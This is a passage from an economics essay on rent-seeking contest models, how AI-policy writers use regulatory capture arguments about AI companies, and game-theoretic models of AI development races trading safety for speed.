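In Tullock's formula only the ratio of efforts matters. A player who spends 10 against 20 has the same chance as one who spends 1,000 against 2,000. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the difference matters, so that 10 against 20 is the same as 1,000 against 1,010. For two players,

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (rival's effort − own effort)))

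where e is about 2.718 and k sets how much the gap counts.

Hirshleifer was thinking partly of war. Under Tullock's formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends a single dollar. In real wars, refuges, poor information and fatigue limit what the stronger army can take, and a country that surrenders may keep something because the victor finds it hard to seize everything. In Hirshleifer's formula with k = 0.04, a player who spends nothing against a rival's 25 still has a 27 percent chance of winning.

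Hirshleifer's formula makes peace possible, meaning that both players can spend nothing. In Tullock's contest they can't both stay at zero, because either could then raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent with the smallest possible bid. With Hirshleifer's formula, a prize of $100 and k = 0.04, the first dollar raises a player's chance by only one percentage point, which is worth exactly a dollar, and later dollars add less. Neither player gains by spending, so each can expect $50. In Tullock's raffle, they would together spend half the prize. If the prize is larger or the gap in spending counts for more, the first dollar returns more than a dollar, and both players have a reason to spend.

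One side may also spend nothing. Hirshleifer used the same k and supposed that the prize was worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first player spends about 66 and wins 93 percent of the time, while the second spends nothing and expects to gain 6.7. In Tullock's raffle, the second player would spend 16 for a 20 percent chance of winning and an expected net gain of 4.

Skaperdas's *Contest success functions* (1996) derived both formulas from basic conditions, chiefly that a third player's effort does not affect the relative chances of the other two. Tullock's formula follows if all chances stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, and Hirshleifer's follows if they stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort. Choosing between the formulas therefore means making a claim about the contest, and the choice can change the predicted waste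 from half the rent to none. Economists have mostly used Tullock's. Jia and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since in many models Hirshleifer's formula leaves no equilibrium in which players choose fixed amounts.

### Why lobbyists seem to spend so little

Laboratory subjects usually spend more than the model predicts, but interest groups seem to spend much less. By 1972, Tullock had noticed how little these groups spend. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) took up his puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, asking why Americans contribute so little to campaigns if government policies are worth so much and contributions influence them.

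Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributors are mostly not buying policies. People give more as their incomes rise, as they do with other things they enjoy spending on. Contributions had not risen appreciably relative to gross domestic product in over a century. Only one in four earlier studies supported the belief that contributions buy legislators' votes, and they found little relationship themselves once they allowed for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituents. This is good evidence about campaign contributions, but it leaves out most of what Krueger and Posner counted, such as lobbyists' salaries, idle factories and failed licence applications.

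Tullock's favourite explanation for low spending on lobbying was that voters punish politicians for obvious handouts. Hillman and Ursprung retell his example of a government that wants to reward bus drivers. Taxpayers would notice a pay rise, so the government subsidizes unprofitable routes instead, which increases the demand for drivers. Suppose the subsidy costs $10 million but the drivers gain only $2 million, because the rest goes on fuel, buses and the wages of drivers nobody needed. The drivers will compete only for the $2 million, so their lobbying will seem strangely low to an observer who compares it with the $10 million. Most of the subsidy is still wasted on running nearly empty buses, even though little is spent on lobbying.

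Spending falls further when firms free-ride, leaving others to pay for their industry's campaign. Suppose a tariff on steel would bring each of 100 steelmakers $1 million and cost each of 100 car makers $1 million. If each industry acted as a single player in Tullock's raffle, the two would spend $50 million in total. If every firm decides alone, it considers only its own $1 million, and by Hillman and Ursprung's formula the two industries spend $500,000 in total. Doubling the number of firms on each side would not change that sum. Trade associations exist partly to overcome free-riding, so actual spending should lie between the two figures.

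Long contests can also discourage the players. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied rivals who fight a series of battles, as Apple and Samsung did over patents from 2011 to 2018. After an early win, the player who is behind has less reason to spend, so the leader can spend less too. In a best-of-many series, total spending stays below the value of the prize by a definite margin, however long the series is. Spending approaches the full value of the prize only in contests where a leader can easily lose the lead.

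Hillman and Ursprung argue that free-riding and accountability restrain rent-seeking mainly in democracies. Under an autocrat, individuals can seek favours for themselves and receive them openly, so spending is more likely to be as high as the basic model predicts. Case studies of African autocracies fit this account, but they describe rent-seeking without measuring how much of the rents it uses up. Hillman and Long, in *Rent Seeking*, note that data are scarce and that people deny having sought rents. Researchers have therefore turned to indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers in a population, or whether a capital city has more expensive restaurants and golf courses where lobbyists could meet officials.

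## What writers on AI borrowed, and why

Writers on AI regulation borrowed the idea of rent-seeking mainly to explain why a company might support rules for its own industry. Economists who model races between AI developers borrowed Tullock's contest formula.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI developers

In arguments about regulation, rent-seeking usually appears with regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to shape its own regulation to its advantage. George Stigler, who had signed one of the rejections of Tullock's 1967 article, set out the theory of capture in 1971. A handful of firms with a lot to gain from a rule can organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little, so the firms have more influence over its content.

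Bruce Yandle later explained how such rules win public support. When American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops had to close. The Baptists made the public case for the bans, and the two groups did not need to coordinate.

In an analysis, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the established developers as the bootleggers. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and five or six companies have held the technical lead in turn, with another ten close behind. Firms under this pressure may welcome rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. They also know more about their systems than legislators do, and they have already paid to set up lobbying operations, while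 the founders of future companies have no lobbyists. The institute grants that many safety advocates are sincere, and that some firms take part in rule-making only because they expect harsher rules if they stay away.

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, used the theory to argue against a single government regulator for the most advanced AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he treats "rent-seeking" and "regulatory capture" as two names for the way regulated firms shape rules to suit their business, and cites Krueger's 1974 article. Krueger is an odd source for this, because she took the import quota as given and asked what firms spent on getting licences under it.

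Capture and rent-seeking can also occur separately. Ball notes that officials may defer to a company simply because its engineers understand the technology better. The company then captures its regulator while spending almost nothing, so there is little rent-seeking. Two coalitions may also spend large sums fighting over a bill that fails, which wastes resources without any capture.

Ball worries less about technology companies than about teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI may replace. He argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulatory moats, rules that protect established firms because new rivals find them costlier to meet. A central regulator would give the other groups one office to lobby, for instance for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review what an AI system produces. This is close to Tullock's original subject,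 since these groups would be seeking protection from a cheaper competitor, much as a steelmaker seeks a tariff.

Ball's alternative would let developers opt into oversight by competing private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. But that protection is itself a privilege worth lobbying for. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, objected to a California bill on similar grounds, arguing that it would let developers certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defense in court.

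### The charge against Amodei's plan

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

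A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion and 50 percent at a company with revenue of $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had made a similar point in July, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a proposed certification process.

Sacks's argument works best for audits and assessments, and only if small developers must also pay for them. It is weaker for the waiting period, which sets a company back more the more useful its newest model would be for building the next one. VandeHei and Allen add the reply that small models also carry risks, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Legislators can exempt small developers and accept the risk from their models, or cover them and accept that this gives large developers some protection from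 competition.

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether the accusation was hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from the technology industry. Opponents of a rule, like its supporters, can have a financial interest in the outcome.

AI companies have also lobbied against rules. AI Now recounts that in 2023 they presented themselves as firmly supporting regulation, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it qualified support, and the governor vetoed it.

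This record counts against the idea that large AI companies want regulation in general. It is still consistent with the theory of capture, because SB 1047 applied only to the largest companies and so offered them no protection from small rivals. Stigler would expect a firm to support rules that protect it from competitors and oppose those that don't. AI Now sees industry influence elsewhere, in the safety standards that British and American government institutes developed with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI.

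### Whether the lobbying is a waste

A firm may profit from a rule that is still worth having. In *Rent Seeking*, presented at a seminar in 1983, the economist E. C. Pasour argued that calling lobbying wasteful requires applying "the observer's own standard of value". Teachers who lobby for public education are wasting resources if it is not a proper task of government, but not necessarily if it is. Pasour made the same point about orders limiting sales of American oranges, which some economists considered a remedy for unstable markets and others considered a cartel.

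By this reasoning, the cost of campaigning for AI audits is a waste only if the audits do too little good, and an accusation of capture doesn't show whether they do. Pasour still thought the pursuit of transfers was a growing problem. His objection also leaves people free to add up what firms spend, but calling the total a loss requires a judgement about value.

The available totals for AI are a poor measure of that loss. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, had $31 million at the end of the second quarter of 2026, after passing $20 million to affiliated groups. The $31 million is a balance held for election campaigns, so it measures neither spending nor lobbying. Rent dissipation is the share of a rent that is spent competing for it, so calculating it also requires the value of the rent. For example, $31 million would be 31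 percent of the rent if favourable rules were worth $100 million to the donors, but only 0.3 percent if they were worth $10 billion. The fund's accounts also leave out whatever its opponents spend.

In their arguments about capture, Ball and the R Street Institute use the theory to question motives and predict who will gain, which requires no measurement. Neither estimates the value of the rents or applies Posner's assumption that competition uses up all of it.

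### Races without a raffle

An AI race is competition between companies or states to reach advanced AI first, in which speed may come at the expense of safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model in 2016. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, each team in the model has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score is certain to win. The model therefore differs from Tullock's contest, a raffle in which a weaker rival always has some chance.

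Suppose the leading team is ahead in capability by 0.2, and each team considers a rival's victory 80 percent as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.25, the gap divided by 0.8, which leaves a 75 percent risk of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05, for an expected payoff of about 0.05. It expects the same payoff if it loses, because the leader's victory has a 25 percent chance of being safe, and a rival's safe victory is worth 0.2 to it. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by undercutting it. More teams raise the risk, because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller.

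Bova and colleagues added an agreement that the winner gives part of its profits to good causes, which makes losing matter less. If the winner gives away half, and the teams consider such a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety in this example rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

### Tullock's formula with a shared danger

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled a contest that the weaker developer can still win. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is Tullock's formula with R equal to 1. But performance grows more slowly than the computing power devoted to it. If performance grows with the square root of computing power, a developer that devotes four times as much computing power to performance as its rival is only twice as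 likely to win. Measured in computing power, R is then one half.

Jensen and colleagues used a model that keeps Tullock's assumption that effort costs money to study the probability of disaster. They asked whether more expensive computing power would make a race between identical developers safer, and found that it depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose safety, like performance, grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. If doubling performance also cuts safety to a quarter, buying four times as much computing power for both purposes halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. A higher price then makes the race safer, because developers buy less. If doubling performance reduces safety by less than half, a higher price makes the race more dangerous.

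Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, replaced the spending in Tullock's formula with the strength of each developer's technology. He began with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere but also that Germany would build the bomb first. In his model, each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger. If the least restricted technology passes an unknown limit, there is a catastrophe and every developer loses 1. Otherwise the winner gains π and the others get nothing. When π is 0.1, the winner gains a tenth of what each developer would lose in a catastrophe.

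Neither restraint nor recklessness costs the rivals money here, so they use up no resources and there is no rent dissipation of the kind Posner tried to measure. The harm is the risk of a catastrophe, which they all share.

A developer that is more cautious than its most reckless rival faces that rival's risk anyway. By loosening its restrictions to match, it improves its chance of winning without adding any danger. All developers therefore end up equally reckless, and the one that values victory most determines how reckless. In the safest equilibrium, they stop at the point where loosening restrictions by another 1 percent would cut the chance of survival by this many percent:

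R(N − 1)π ÷ (N(N + π))

Developers accept more danger when this number is larger. When π is small, the number almost equals what each player would spend in Tullock's contest for a prize of π. In that contest, each player spends less as more rivals enter, although total spending rises. The risk in Polborn's model depends only on the most reckless developer, not on the total, so a third competitor can make the race safer.

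With R equal to 1 and π equal to 0.1, the number falls from 0.024 for two developers to 0.022 for three. With π equal to 10, it rises from 0.42 to 0.51. The change switches from a fall to a rise at π = 1. Each additional rival reduces what a developer can expect to gain if everyone survives, so the developer loses less in a catastrophe. When the prize is large enough, this effect outweighs the other.

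Polborn thought π was unlikely to exceed 1, since a developer with π equal to 1 would accept a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. This is convincing if the catastrophe is human extinction. But he also counts lesser harms, such as severe economic disruption, as catastrophes, and a start-up close to bankruptcy might accept a coin toss between victory and one of those.

In Polborn's worked example, risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. His formula then gives the following probabilities of catastrophe, if the technology can become that dangerous.

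| π | R | 2 developers | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 42% | 39% | 21% |
| 10 | 1 | 29% | 34% | 31% |

In Polborn's model, when R is 30, a technology that is 10 percent stronger is about 17 times as likely to win. Two developers then run a 42 percent risk of catastrophe for a prize worth a tenth of the damage. If the damage is counted as 1, each developer can expect to lose about 0.39, although each would expect to gain about 0.05 if both kept their technology almost fully restricted. Such a loss cannot occur in equilibrium in Tullock's contest, because a player can avoid it by bidding nothing, whereas a developer that drops out in Polborn's model is still exposed to the catastrophe.

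### Time in place of money

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. Again neither firm pays for its effort, which is the time it spends in the race. Fudenberg and Koh say their leading example follows Tullock's 1980 essay, but its formula is exponential, so market share depends on the gap between the firms, as in Hirshleifer's contest, and not on the ratio. With one set of their numbers, both firms stop after 1.0 units of time if they share the market equally whatever they do. If a lead of one unit makes a firm's market share 2.7 times its rival's, they may go on for up to 3.5 units of time.

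These limits apply when each firm can see at once that the other has stopped. If firms find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. This result requires mainly that a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and it does not depend on the contest formula.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used Hirshleifer's formula by name, with arrival dates in place of spending. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan assumes that three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates that a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. Gan presents both figures as an illustration. Gan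 set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed, so the calculation shows how much a lead would have to matter to produce such a race, but is not evidence that it matters that much.

In Gan's model, unlike Polborn's, extra competitors speed up the race. Two companies take about 28 months and four take about 15. The results differ mainly because the models divide the danger differently. Gan's main version assigns each company an equal share of the industry's total risk, so each company takes less of the danger into account when there are more of them. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer faces the whole danger however many rivals it has. When Gan instead gave each company a fixed amount of risk, companies could slow down as others entered, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

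### Reasons for the borrowing

Some of these writers explain their choices. Ball recommends public choice, the branch of economics that Tullock helped to found, because it studies what officials, lobbyists and politicians are likely to do rather than what a regulation is supposed to achieve. Gan chose Hirshleifer's formula because it leaves every company's odds unchanged if they all arrive a month earlier. Polborn saw a gap in the study of contests because he knew of no earlier model in which a player's effort affected both its chance of winning and the risk of a catastrophe.

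Other reasons have to be inferred. AI companies have repeatedly asked for regulation of their own products, which is puzzling if firms dislike rules. Capture gives critics an explanation that does not require them to decide whether AI is dangerous. For economists, a contest formula reduces a long-running disagreement, over whether the first developer will take the whole market or others can catch up, to a single number that they can vary. Neither Gan nor Polborn measured this number, but when Gan halved it, the modeled risk of catastrophe fell from 75 to 49 percent.
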